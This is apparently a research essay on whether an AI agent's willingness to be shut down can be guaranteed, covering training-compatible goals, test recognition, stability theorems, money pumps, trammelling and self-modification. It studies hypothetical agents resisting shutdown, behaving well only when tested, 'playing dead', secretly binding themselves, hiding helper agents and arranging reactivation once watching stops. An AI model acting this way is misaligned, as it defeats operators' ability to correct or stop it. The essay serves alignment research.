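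Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent can enter a waiting state and stay there. Waiting forever is then worth ten times the reward for one step of waiting, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. If the agent's goal gives a reward of 12 for shutdown and 1 for each step of waiting, the agent shuts down, because 12 is more than 10. If we swap the two rewards, shutdown is worth 1 and waiting forever is worth 120, so the agent waits instead. The swap affects only states that the agent never visited in training, so the new goal fits the training record as well as the old one.

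If the agent can return to *n* states often enough, then for every goal that favours shutdown, *n* others favour avoiding it, one for each possible swap. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that if the agent is equally likely to learn any training-compatible goal, the probability that it avoids shutdown is at least *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 90% for nine such states.

Thorstad objects to the assumption that these goals are equally likely. Suppose you come across an unattended albino snake. You could steal it, kill it, use it to scare children or walk away. You have never been in this situation before, but having several other options doesn't make you unlikely to walk away. You have learned what theft is, and you apply that to new cases. Thorstad argues that AI systems also learn features of situations that carry over to new ones, so a model that won't steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino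 one.

This is a good reason not to treat *n*/(*n* + 1) as a forecast. The figure also comes from a model of agents that maximise a single reward function, which an agent with preference gaps doesn't do. But the engineer's problem remains even if the goals are not equally likely. Her training record fits some goals that favour shutdown and others that don't, so she needs a reason to rule out those that don't.

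Thorstad suggests that if an agent learned to recognise shutdown requests as a single kind of thing, and to comply with them, there is reason to expect it to comply with requests it hasn't seen before. Investigating whether it learned this doesn't require first deciding what the agent wants. The results of Biyani and colleagues suggest that current models haven't fully learned it, since they failed to comply with some wordings several times as often as with others. Thorstad also expects the details of a request to matter, and thinks an agent is more likely to comply with an urgent request that comes with good reasons.

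Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is therefore a problem for both views. Their agent has a goal that determines what it does in the new situation, but the engineer can't predict its choice because she doesn't know which goal it learned. Someone who holds the underlying-preference view would need evidence about the agent's preferences beyond its behaviour in training.

### When an agent can recognise a test

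Predictions from tests are even less reliable if the agent can tell when it is being tested. Suppose an agent allows shutdown whenever the situation looks like a test, and resists otherwise. It would pass every test it recognised, and the engineer would learn nothing about its behaviour in deployment by running more tests of the same kind.

Language models can already recognise some tests, and they sometimes mention this in their written reasoning. How often they mention it varies with the model and with how realistic the test is, and a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. Recognising a test does not necessarily change what a model does, but Smith and colleagues warn that a system with goals of its own could behave helpfully in testing and then act against its developers in deployment.

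An engineer need not make any claim about an agent's motives to study whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. Smith and colleagues suggest varying how obvious an evaluation is and measuring whether the model's behaviour changes. If an agent resists shutdown in 0% of blatant tests, 2% of subtle ones and 6% of very realistic ones, the engineer should expect a higher rate in deployment. If the rate stays at zero, she has some reason to expect the same in deployment. Some of Biyani and colleagues' tests used recorded sessions from real developers, which give the model fewer clues that it is being tested.

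The reason for the agent's good behaviour in tests still affects what she should predict. Smith and colleagues compare two kinds of deception in animals. A dog that doesn't need to go out may whine at the door because whining has led to playtime before, or because it expects its owner to form a false belief. We could test this by seeing whether the dog gives up when its owner is clearly sceptical. An agent might likewise have learned a reflex triggered by a few familiar signs of a test, or it might work out from any available evidence whether someone is watching. Removing the familiar signs would stop triggering the reflex, but the second agent might still recognise the test. Because the two explanations make different predictions, the choice between them is an empirical question under the dilemma.

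However, every situation the engineer stages is a test, and a capable agent may recognise it as one from a clue she missed. She can also record how the agent responds to real shutdown requests in deployment, but by then a failure could do real harm. If the agent recognises her tests, she needs to know something besides their results to predict how it will respond to a shutdown attempt that it doesn't think is a test.

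### Stability without preferences

One possibility is a mathematical proof that small changes in an agent's surroundings can't much affect whether it shuts down. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, prove two results of this kind. They represent a setting as a Markov decision process, in which each action in each state earns a reward and determines the probabilities of the next state. Some states, such as being shut down, count as safe, and the agent can't leave them once it enters.

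For their first theorem, they need a way to measure how similar two settings are. They define the distance between a state *s*₁ in one setting and a state *s*₂ in the other as

*d*(*s*₁, *s*₂) = max over actions *a* of [*c*ᵣ |*r*₁(*s*₁, *a*) − *r*₂(*s*₂, *a*)| + *c*ₜ W(*P*₁(*s*₁, *a*), *P*₂(*s*₂, *a*))].

The first term is the difference between the rewards for taking the same action in the two states. In the second term, *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the probability distributions over the states that action could lead to, and W measures how far we would have to move probability between states to turn *P*₁ into *P*₂. W uses *d* itself as the distance between states, so two states are close only if they also lead to similar futures. The weights *c*ᵣ and *c*ₜ add up to 1. To compare whole settings, Gunter and colleagues match each state in either setting with the closest state in the other, and take the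 largest of the resulting distances.

A setting is (*N*, ε)-safe if every policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best possible reaches a safe state in at most *N* steps on average, wherever it starts. The theorem is that for any (*N*, ε)-safe setting, there is some δ between 0 and 1 such that every setting less than δ away from it is (*N* + 1, ε/2)-safe, provided that the nearby setting's safe states are more than √δ away from all its other states.

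The last condition is necessary because of what Gunter and colleagues call "playing dead". They take a safe setting and redirect every path that led to shutdown into a dormant state, where the agent can choose an action with a small chance of returning it to work. If that chance is one in a thousand, the agent lies dormant for a thousand steps on average and then starts again. The new setting is very close to the old one because dormancy is so similar to shutdown, but nearly optimal agents never shut down for good. Something like this could happen if a computing service suspended an agent and restarted it when demand rose. The engineer can look for such states without knowing anything about the agent's preferences.

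But to apply the theorem, she has to know something very like a preference. The theorem covers policies that are nearly optimal for a known reward function in both the old and new settings, so she would have to know which reward function her agent nearly maximises and that it will continue to do so in deployment. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not cover agents that learn a different goal from the one they were trained on.

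The second theorem needs no reward function. It applies to a fixed policy, such as a trained language model whose weights no longer change. Each state is represented by its embedding, which is the network's internal representation of the input. If two inputs have similar embeddings, and the network's output can't change too quickly as the embedding changes, the model must respond to them similarly.

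Gunter and colleagues measure the size of a change in the setting as

½ × |S| × *b* × (total movement of the states) + (total change in the transition probabilities),

where |S| is the number of states and *b* limits how quickly the policy's action probabilities can change as an embedding moves. For small enough changes, the probability that the agent eventually reaches a safe state falls by less than the size of the change multiplied by

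(1/(1 − λ)) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × (number of safe states).

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for the states from which the agent can still reach safety. Roughly, the closer λ is to 1, the longer the agent may take to reach safety.

Suppose there is one safe state and the agent has a 1% chance of entering it at each step, so λ is 0.99. The multiplier is then 100 × 101, or 10,100. To guarantee that the probability of shutdown falls by less than one percentage point, the change must be smaller than about one millionth. With a million states, *b* equal to 1 and unchanged transition probabilities, the same guarantee requires the total movement of all the states to be less than about two trillionths. Gunter and colleagues concede that their bounds may be too weak to allow more than small changes.

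Their definition of safety is also weaker than the engineer's, because it counts an agent as safe if the agent eventually shuts down, even if it resists first. They suggest that developers could define the safe states more strictly, for example by counting only shutdown within five minutes of deployment. The engineer could require shutdown within a minute of a request, but she would then have to show that the agent met this condition in her tests.

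A stability argument could do without preferences, but it would need much tighter bounds on how the network responds to new inputs, and it would need test inputs to be close to deployment inputs. Gunter and colleagues expect it to become harder to keep them close as models improve, because a model that can distinguish tests from deployment will represent them differently. However, the engineer can measure the distance between those representations, so she might at least discover that her tests no longer resemble deployment in the way the theorem requires.

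### Knowing the mechanism

An engineer might also justify her predictions by finding out how the network produces its choices. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which researchers trained a network to do modular addition, which is addition that wraps round like the hours on a clock. At first the network memorised the answers, scoring 100% on its training problems but poorly on new ones. With more training, it developed a general method and did well on both. A researcher who tested it only on its training problems would have seen perfect answers in both phases. If she had known which method it was using, she could have predicted how it would do on new problems.

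A shutdown engineer would want to know how her agent decides whether to stop. If it has memorised an answer for each kind of shutdown request in its training, she should not expect it to handle unfamiliar requests well. If it identifies who is asking and what they want, and stops whenever an authorised person tells it to, she has reason to expect it to stop in situations she hasn't tested.

To make this argument, she would first have to find the parts of the network that cause the agent's choices about shutdown. Finding parts that carry information about shutdown isn't enough, because the rest of the network may not use that information. She would have to alter the parts she finds and check whether the agent's choices change as she predicts. She would also need evidence that the same parts control its choices in unfamiliar situations, and that nothing else in the network can override them.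 Ruling out an override is hard, because some other part of the network might become active only in a situation she hasn't thought of.

There may be no such mechanism to find. Smith and colleagues imagine a model that is just an enormous table of stored responses. Knowing how it retrieves one response would not reveal what the others are. They also describe a chess program that often plays a particular kind of attack, although no part of the program represents it. The pattern arises from the program's general search for good moves, but an opponent could still use the pattern to predict its play. Similarly, an agent might reliably allow shutdown even if no single part of its network was responsible. The guarantee could then be true, but this way of supporting it would fail.

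Representationalists might say that an engineer who found the right mechanism would have discovered the agent's preferences. For instance, if the network's predictions about shutdown never influenced its choices, it would be natural to say that the agent doesn't care when it is shut down. The engineer can accept or reject that description, because her predictions depend on how the network works and would be the same either way. They hold only while the network keeps working that way, which might change if the agent can retrain or rewrite itself.

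## Checking how reflection and self-modification could remove neutrality

A neutral agent that can rewrite itself has a reason to stop being neutral if it expects to do better, by its current preferences, with different preferences in future. Thornley and his critics have found several situations in which this might happen.

### Completing preferences to avoid exploitation

A money pump is a series of trades, each of which an agent is willing to make, that leaves it worse off than if it hadn't traded. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses money pumps to defend each axiom of expected utility theory, including completeness. The pump against incomplete preferences is called the single-souring money pump.

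Suppose an agent has a preference gap between short and long runs. It holds a voucher for Long-2, a long run with two coins.

1. Someone offers to swap the voucher for Short-1, a short run with one coin. The agent has no preference between the two, so it may accept.
2. Someone then offers to swap Short-1 for Long-1, a long run with one coin. Again the agent has no preference, so it may accept.

The agent now has a long run with one coin (Long-1), when it could have kept a long run with two (Long-2). If it accepts each offer half the time, it ends up with Long-2 half the time, and with Short-1 and Long-1 a quarter of the time each.

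An agent that foresaw this might complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley finds versions of this argument in the work of Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. For example, before the first offer, the agent could give itself a firm preference for long runs with probability three quarters, and a firm preference for short runs otherwise. It would then get Long-2 three quarters of the time and Short-1 a quarter of the time. The only change is that Long-2 replaces Long-1, which is an improvement by its original preferences. The agent should therefore be willing to accept a small loss to rewrite itself, and three quarters of the time it would become an agent that prefers long runs.

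Thornley replies that the agent can avoid the loss without changing its preferences by making a plan and sticking to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. Before the first offer, the agent sees three possible plans: keep Long-2, swap once, or swap twice. Swapping twice leads to Long-1, which is worse than Long-2, so the agent rules out that plan and chooses at random between the other two. If it chooses to swap once, it refuses the second offer. It never ends up with Long-1, so it has nothing to gain by completing its preferences.

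Thornley had already argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem shows agents must either maximise expected utility or pursue a dominated strategy, meaning one worse than another available to them. He also cites Adam Bales's *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023) among the replies to Omohundro and Yudkowsky.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Sami Petersen, 2023) gives a rule that such an agent could follow, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent works out which plans are acceptable now, then chooses any of these that was not worse than another of them at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that an agent with incomplete preferences never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain if it follows this rule and correctly predicts its own later choices. The rule only breaks ties, so it never requires the agent to choose something it disprefers.

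John Wentworth and David Lorell claim in *Why Not Subagents?* that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies. Suppose an agent can swap Long-1 for Short-1, and then Short-1 for Long-2. If it swaps only for something it prefers, it refuses the first swap and never gets the second coin. Petersen replies that Wentworth and Lorell assume an agent that looks only one step ahead and sticks with a default. An agent that considers whole plans would rule out keeping Long-1, because it could have Long-2 instead.

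Gustafsson argues that resolute choice is irrational because an agent's preference between two options shouldn't depend on what happened in the past. A resolute agent refuses to swap Short-1 for Long-1 only because it once held Long-2. Thornley answers that it hardly matters whether artificial agents are irrational in this sense, provided they can make plans and stick to them.

That is a good answer for an engineer, but it shows only that an agent could keep its preference gaps without being exploited. The experiments with DReST, the reward that makes agents vary the length of their runs, don't test the prediction that trained agents will keep their preference gaps. In the gridworlds, nobody offered the agents a series of trades, and the language models answered one prompt at a time.

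This money pump is less of a threat to neutral+ agents, because their preferences in deployment are complete, which leaves no gap for a trader to exploit. An agent that is neutral but not neutral+ might still have gaps. For instance, it might choose at random between earning $1 now and investing to earn $3 later.

### Trammelling

Resolute choice also changes how the agent chooses between runs of different lengths. After giving up Long-2, it reliably takes Short-1 over Long-1, although it would have chosen between them at random if it had never held Long-2. If its history constrained more and more of its choices in this way, an agent that started with preference gaps might end up behaving as if it had none, which Petersen calls trammelling.

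Petersen argues that trammelling doesn't occur if the agent knows from the start which choices it will face. He gives the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Both are five metres away, in different directions. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't show that it prefers hay. Petersen thinks what matters is that both plans were permissible when the mule chose.

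The agent might instead discover new options as it goes along. Suppose it gives up Long-2 for Short-1, believing that this is its last choice, and then learns that it can swap Short-1 for Long-1. It has to refuse the swap to avoid ending up with something worse than Long-2, so some trammelling occurs. Petersen proves that the effect is limited, at least when chance events play no part. If we group the options that the agent can compare with each other, it will always choose arbitrarily between at least as many options as there are groups. For an agent that can compare all runs of the same length but none of different lengths, each length is a group. With two lengths, it would still choose arbitrarily between the best short run and the best long run.

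Wentworth objected to this argument in the comments on Petersen's post. On his understanding, the agent picks a permissible plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen's rule would therefore make trammelling happen all at once rather than prevent it. Suppose one permissible plan leads to somebody pressing the shutdown button and another leads to nobody pressing it. Wentworth feared that the agent would choose one of these plans and then stop its operators from changing the outcome. For corrigibility, he wrote, "ex-post behavioral trajectories are the thing I care about", meaning what the agent ends up doing rather than which plans were permissible beforehand.

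Petersen replied that the permissible plans matter because they show where the agent has no preference. If short and long runs are both permissible, the agent doesn't mind moving probability from one to the other. If only long runs were permissible, it would have a reason to protect its chance of a long run. Petersen agreed that this isn't enough to ensure the agent allows shutdown, and that the rest of Thornley's conditions are also needed.

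Wentworth is right that an engineer can't guarantee that an agent won't block the button just because the agent might have chosen a different plan. But Neutrality helps if it applies to whole plans. Continuing and guarding the button takes more resources than continuing and leaving it alone. If guarding the button only makes a long run more likely, the agent would reliably choose to leave it alone, so the agent Wentworth describes would never arise.

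It is still unclear whether Petersen's rule and Neutrality are compatible in this way. Wentworth eventually said that his view depended mainly on whether a capable agent following Petersen's rule could still refuse to spend resources on changing whether the button gets pressed. Petersen thought the results on trammelling gave no reason to doubt that it could, but he had not yet worked out how an agent would behave if it followed the rule and satisfied Thornley's other conditions.

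Another commenter raised a different problem, that an agent may accept one outcome in order to reach another. An agent that holds Long-1 and sees that it can reach Long-2 by way of Short-1 will never simply keep Long-1. Similarly, an agent might arrange to be reactivated later in better conditions, then allow itself to become inactive so that people stop watching it. This resembles the "playing dead" that Gunter and colleagues describe. Petersen pointed out that the rule also lets the agent stop at Short-1. That answers the objection that the agent must favour long runs, but it doesn't rule out the plan to reactivate.

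### Preferences that change with a coin toss

Even if all the agent's preferences in deployment are complete, they may still be open to exploitation. Expected utility theory includes an axiom called Independence. It says that if you prefer X to Y, you should also prefer a given chance of X to the same chance of Y, when you would get some third thing Z otherwise. Thornley shows that neutral agents violate this axiom, using three lotteries like these:

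| Lottery | Chance of a short run | Dollars if short | Chance of a long run | Dollars if long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 6 |
| Y | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 5 |
| Z | 0 | – | 1 | 1 |

A neutral agent prefers X to Y, because X earns the same in a short run and a dollar more in a long one. But suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent gets Z or gets to choose between X and Y. If the agent plans to choose X, the average earnings in a long run are

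(0.1 × 6 + 0.5 × 1) / 0.6 ≈ 1.83.

If it plans to choose Y, they are

(0.4 × 5 + 0.5 × 1) / 0.9 ≈ 2.78.

Before the toss, the agent prefers to plan on Y. A short run earns $1 either way, but Y adds more good long runs, which offset the poor long runs from Z that bring down the average.

Someone could use this to take the agent's money. Suppose a neutral+ agent will get X if it wins the toss. Before the toss, it pays 10 cents to get Y instead. If it wins, it pays another 10 cents to change back to X, so it has paid 20 cents to get what it would have gotten anyway. If it loses, it has paid 10 cents and gotten nothing in return.

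An agent that looks ahead would see that it would change back, and would keep its money. But before the toss, it would still be better off if its later self chose Y. If it could rewrite itself to prefer Y to X, it would pay up to about 47 cents to do so, given that its utility is the number of dollars it earns.

Thornley acknowledges this concern. Suppose the agent has made the change, and that allowing shutdown leads to X while resisting leads to Y. The agent will now resist, accepting a dollar less if the run is long in order to raise the chance of a long run from 20% to 80%. Neutrality is supposed to prevent this.

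Resolute choice protected the agent's neutrality in the first money pump, but it doesn't help here. An agent that made its plan before the toss and stuck to it would avoid both fees, but it would do so by choosing Y, as if it had already lost its neutrality.

Petersen's proofs don't settle this case either. For choices under uncertainty, Petersen represents an agent's preferences by a set of ordinary probability and desirability functions. Preferences of that kind satisfy Independence, which a neutral agent's preferences violate.

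### Binding itself in advance

An agent can also keep its preferences and arrange for something else to act against them later. Thornley adapts an example of this from Soares and colleagues, who call the problem "managing the news".

An agent earns $1 at each of its first two steps, and learns the result of a coin toss along the way. If the news is bad, it will run for a third step and earn nothing more. If the news is good, it could earn $3 at the third step, but there is an 80% chance that people will shut it down first. Before it learns the result, the agent can build a robot to resist its shutdown. The robot would act only if the news is good, and would then cut the chance of early shutdown from 80% to 20%.

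| Outcome | Total earned | Probability without the robot | Probability with the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad news, three steps | $2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good news, two steps | $2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Good news, three steps | $5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A two-step run earns $2 with or without the robot. But a three-step run earns an average of $2.50 without the robot and about $3.33 with it, because more of the three-step runs now follow good news. If the robot is free, a neutral agent reliably builds it.

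Thornley first replies that the agent must be able to bind itself. Suppose it can't build the robot in advance, and the good news has already arrived. If resisting would now cost $1, the agent earns less at each length by resisting, so a neutral agent won't resist. This claim about behaviour follows from Neutrality.

However, it conflicts with Thornley's earlier reply that agents can escape money pumps by making plans and sticking to them. A resolute agent doesn't need a robot. Suppose it could spend 50 cents after hearing good news to get the same protection from shutdown. If it planned in advance to do this, it would average $1.50 for a two-step run and about $3.11 for a three-step run. These add up to $4.61, more than the $4.50 it scores by planning not to resist. A neutral+ agent would therefore adopt the plan and, if resolute, resist when the good news came.

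The engineer needs an agent that sticks to its plans when it has no preference about what to do next, but abandons them when it does. An agent that follows Petersen's rule does this if it predicts its own later choices. It knows that after the good news it won't want to sacrifice anything to resist, so it can't plan to do so. But an agent trained to follow through on its plans in general might learn to stick to them even when it prefers to abandon them, and no experiment has yet shown which of these behaviors training would produce.

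Thornley's second reply is that binding itself will cost the agent something. If the robot costs $1, the average falls to $1 for a two-step run and about $2.33 for a three-step run, so the agent doesn't build it. On the same figures, a neutral+ agent would build a robot that cost less than about 42 cents. Neutrality+ predicts what the agent will do at each price, but not what the price will be. The claim that the price will usually be high enough to deter the agent is a forecast. Developers can influence the price, for example by denying the agent access to its own weights.

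He also expects such attempts to be visible. Suppose the agent can build the robot secretly for $1, with a 1% chance of immediate shutdown, or openly for 50 cents, with a 99% chance. A neutral agent prefers to build it openly, because that costs less at each trajectory length and the agent ignores the difference in the odds of shutdown. People could then notice and shut the agent down.

The agent's choice between these two robots follows from Neutrality, but it is a further assumption that the open method will take the least effort. The assumption is plausible for a physical robot, which would be hard to build without anyone noticing. It is less plausible for a program that could bind itself by changing one line in a configuration file, because telling people about the change might take more effort than keeping quiet.

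Finally, Thornley argues that the most attractive way for an agent to bind itself would often be harmless. In the coin example, the agent could arrange to shut itself down immediately after bad news. Every three-step run would then follow good news and earn $5, with or without a robot, so the agent would gain nothing by resisting. More generally, Thornley expects agents in this position to arrange to shut down after all but the very best news. If an agent also arranged to resist after the very best news, it would resist only as often as such news arrived.

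An agent that shuts itself down whenever a day's work looks less than excellent is harmless to people who want to turn it off, but it might be nearly useless, and a company would not keep it. Its developers would probably train it to stop doing this, and the agent would then no longer have shutting itself down as a harmless alternative to resisting shutdown.

Thornley gives the same replies to the worry about Independence, adding that agents will probably find it difficult to modify their own preferences. He offers no experimental evidence about how difficult or visible this would be, or how many resources it would take. An engineer who relies on these replies should test them on the system she plans to deploy, checking what it can change about itself and whether her monitoring would detect the changes.

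### Building successors

An agent could remain neutral but create other agents that aren't. Thorstad sets aside the requirement that a system stay correctable as it evolves, but Thornley considers what would happen if his paperclip agent made new agents to help it.

Thornley expects the agent to copy itself, because making an equally capable helper that wasn't neutral would be harder. The agent would have to change the right parameters without damaging the rest. That would probably require a training process, and the agent would then face an alignment problem of its own, because the helper might not do what the agent wanted. Thornley adds that it would be easier for people to watch for agents training new agents than for every possible form of resistance.

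A neutral agent makes a copy rather than training a new helper if both lead to equally good results at each length and training costs more. But the claims that copies will do the job as well, that changing them will be hard and that people will notice are forecasts, which don't follow from neutrality. A copy may do worse if the job needs a specialised helper or a much smaller one that is cheaper to run.

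Neutrality can give an agent a reason to protect its helpers from shutdown. It applies only to the length of the agent's own run, and Thornley defines shutdown narrowly so that neutral agents will still take care of themselves in other ways. In one of his examples, a rubbish-collecting robot can cross a busy road immediately or wait for a gap in the traffic. It knows that it will be shut down at the fifth step either way. Crossing immediately gives it an even chance of earning 4 or being hit by a car and earning nothing, for an average of 2. Waiting earns it 3, and since both runs are the same length, the robot waits.

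The paperclip agent might see the loss of a helper in the same way. Suppose it has launched a helper that will make ten paperclips unless people switch it off, which they have a 50% chance of doing. By giving up one paperclip, the agent can hide the helper and raise the helper's chance of finishing to 90%. The agent's expected gain from the helper, after subtracting the paperclip it gave up, is then eight paperclips instead of five, however long its own run turns out to be. Neutrality therefore implies that the agent will reliably hide the helper.

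Thornley's argument that a neutral agent would not give up anything to conceal its activities works when discovery would only bring forward the agent's own shutdown. In this case, the agent would also lose the helper's work if it were discovered. It would have the same reason to hide an exact copy of itself, even though the copy would not give up anything to avoid being switched off.

Developers might handle this with one shutdown signal for an agent and everything it launches, so that a run ends only when all of them have stopped. They would then have to train the agent to be neutral about how long the whole group runs. Cullen and colleagues used DReST to train models to vary only the length of their own runs.

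## Deciding whether lasting neutrality needs a fact about preferences

The revisions in the last section could tempt an agent that really is neutral. Another agent might look neutral only because of some quirk of its training, which it would remove if it could. Until then, the two agents might make all the same choices. That possibility is behind the main argument for the underlying-preference view:

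1. An agent that can revise itself judges possible revisions by its present standards.
2. Ascriptions that fit all of the agent's ordinary choices can imply different standards.
3. By some of these standards the agent should keep its neutrality, and by others it should get rid of it.
4. So whether the agent's neutrality lasts depends on which ascription is true.
5. So nobody can guarantee that its neutrality will last without a fact about which ascription is true.

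An agent with a preference gap between short and long runs has nothing to regret when it takes a short one, because it gave up nothing that it preferred. The gap itself gives it no reason to change. (Bets on a coin toss might still give it one, so even an engineer who knew about the gap could not be sure that it would last.)

Suppose the agent prefers long runs, but training has taught it to choose at random between short and long runs and never to give up anything for a longer one. It behaves just like the agent with the gap. But if it looks back over its choices, it finds that it took a short run half the time when it could have had a long one, so by its own preferences it would do better without the habit.

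An agent might take a long time to notice that its random choices come from a reflex. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to assess loan applications from data biased against certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model came to describe applicants from those countries in more critical language. It may have planned this to get round the monitor, or it may just have acquired a reflex without being aware of the reason for it. An agent with a reflex like that would have no reason to remove it until the agent studied its own record.

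Even then, it might decide to keep the habit. Thorstad points out that self-preservation can serve one of an agent's goals while obstructing others, such as respecting what people want. An agent that liked long runs but cared more about its operators' wishes might want to keep a habit that stopped it from resisting them. So to apply step 3, we need to know everything the agent cares about and how much it cares about each thing.

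The maximiser that is certain it can't affect its own shutdown is a harder case. Thornley warns that an agent with this kind of false belief may discover the error. Suppose the agent faces the earlier choice, where it must give up one paperclip to resist, and is certain that short and long runs are equally likely whatever it does. It expects two paperclips if it allows shutdown and one if it resists, so it allows shutdown, but it would resist if it learned the real odds.

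But the agent might not see its certainty as an error. Given its present beliefs, a version of itself without the certainty would waste paperclips trying to prevent something that nobody can prevent. If it judged revisions only by their expected results, it would keep the belief. And if it updates by conditioning on its evidence, no evidence can move it from complete certainty. It would find an error only if it also had standards for beliefs themselves, such as fitting the evidence. It might then ask why it thinks other agents can disable their off switches but it can't disable its own.

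### Reflection as one more situation

Someone who holds the dispositional view can accept the first three steps and still reject the conclusion, because what the agent would do after reflecting is one of its dispositions. If two ascriptions imply different decisions about keeping neutrality, they differ about what the agent would do in a situation it could face, and the engineer needs to know which decision it would make. Even if no fact settles which ascription is true, the agent will still do something when it reflects, and the engineer's guarantee is about what it does.

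A similar idea appears in theories on which a person's good is whatever she would want if she were fully informed. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, notes that such theories don't require her to actually have the relevant motivations, only to be disposed to have them, even in circumstances that will never arise.

For the shutdown guarantee, this means also covering an agent that has read its own training record, an agent that has permission to edit its weights, and whatever results from each edit. If an agent rewrites itself and the new version resists shutdown, the guarantee was false, whether or not the new version counts as the same agent.

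The engineer can stage some of these situations, for example by giving a copy of the agent its full record and a set of editing tools in a sealed environment and seeing what it changes. She would then face the usual problem of generalizing from her tests to untried cases, which is probably worse here because reflection can go in so many directions. But that problem concerns evidence, and the claim in Step 5 is stronger: that without a fact about preferences there could be no guarantee at all. This doesn't follow from the earlier steps.

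### Corrections and malfunctions

A defender of the underlying-preference view can answer that an agent is also disposed to make mistakes. This answer draws on Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) discusses at length.

Someone who has never dealt with numbers above 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a function that gives the same results as addition for numbers below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, she should have answered 5. All her past answers fit both functions, so the sceptic asks what makes it true that she meant plus.

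One reply is that she was disposed all along to answer 125. Guardo, in *Two Epistemological Arguments against Two Semantic Dispositionalisms*, lists three objections Kripke raises to such replies. People are disposed to make mistakes, their dispositions don't cover every possible case, and the fact that someone would give an answer doesn't make it the one she ought to give.

The encyclopedia illustrates the problem of mistakes with Smith, who never carries when he adds and so answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If the function he means by "plus" is whichever one fits his answers, then he means addition without carrying and 28 is correct, yet we want to say that he got it wrong.

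The same difficulty arises for an agent that stops being neutral after long reflection. It may always have preferred long runs and corrected a bad habit, or it may have had a preference gap and malfunctioned as it reflected. Either way, it has the same disposition to stop being neutral when given that much time to reflect, so we can't tell from the disposition alone whether the change was a correction or a malfunction. We need a further standard, and the obvious candidate is what the agent preferred beforehand.

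The philosopher Jared Warren tries to solve the problem of mistakes by considering only normal situations, in which people are sober, rested and clear-headed. Someone who means addition will nearly always give the sum in those situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone who meant quus and kept making mistakes might give the same answers. A definition of "normal" could exclude her only by requiring that the person means addition, which is what the definition was supposed to help explain. An engineer would have the same problem if she counted only reflection done with plenty of time, an intact memory and no tampering. She could describe these conditions without mentioning preferences, but they wouldn't ensure that every change the agent made was a correction.

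Kripke objects that we can't learn what someone should answer from her dispositions, only what she will answer. This is a good objection to anyone who defines an agent's real preferences as whatever it would choose after reflection, but the shutdown guarantee doesn't depend on that definition. The engineer wants to know what the agent will do. An agent that keeps its neutrality because of a bug in its reasoning will still allow shutdown, while one that reasons perfectly and concludes that it should get rid of its neutrality may resist.

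The engineer might still find the distinction useful for predicting and preventing failures. Suppose copies of an agent abandon neutrality in 2% of one-hour reflections, 10% of ten-hour reflections and 40% of hundred-hour ones. If the agents are dropping a habit that leaves them worse off, better information and more careful reasoning should make them drop it more often, and she will probably have to retrain them. If their working memory is filling up with errors, restarting them from a clean summary should help. She can try both and compare the rates without first deciding what counts as correct reflection for this agent.

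Kripke's point about cases that dispositions don't cover is harder to answer. Some numbers are so large that nobody could add them without a brain the size of the universe. Simon Blackburn suggests that people may still have dispositions that extend to such numbers, just as a glass on Earth is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri. Paul Boghossian replies that the glass could be physically the same there, whereas a person with a brain that size would no longer be the kind of creature whose dispositions we were asking about.

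An agent that reflected without limit might also have to become a very different system, and its present dispositions might then not determine what it would decide. The engineer can avoid this by stating how long the agent may reflect, how many times it may revise itself and with which tools. Her guarantee then covers only reflection that could happen in deployment.

### When reflection has no single outcome

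Even within those limits, there may be no single answer to what the agent would do on reflection, because the result may depend on the order in which it considers things. Suppose an agent with a preference gap will learn that a trader could exploit the gap, and that it can protect itself by making a plan and sticking to it. If it learns to stick to plans first, the threat of exploitation gives it no reason to change its preferences. If it learns of the threat first, it may protect itself by adopting a firm preference for long runs. When it later learns about sticking to plans, it judges the idea by its new preference and sees no reason to go back.

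With language models, the outcome may also depend on the prompt. Smith and colleagues find that prompts sometimes seem to change what a model believes as well as what it says. The outcome might differ between a model that first reads that its training suppressed its wish to continue and one that first reads that it never had such a wish.

How much this matters depends on whether changes from one session carry over to the next. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of keeping its neutrality in each reflective session. If no session can change the weights, the model loses its neutrality in about three sessions in a hundred, and the next session starts neutral again. But if the model can save a change that applies to every later session, its neutrality has only a 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of surviving a hundred sessions. A single loss may be permanent, because a model that has come to prefer long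 runs will judge any proposal to restore its neutrality by that preference.

Philosophers have run into related problems with idealised desires. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis connected what is valuable with what we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. According to *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, desire-based theories appeal partly because they evaluate a person's life by goals that are not alien to her own. But in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that we can't work out what is good for someone by asking what she would prefer with full information. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's complaint that these theories idealise away limitations that play a fundamental role in how we value things.

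This complaint applies literally to agents trained with DReST, which learned to choose at random because they couldn't remember their earlier choices. When we ask what such an agent would choose if it remembered everything, we remove the limitation that made random choice the best policy in training.

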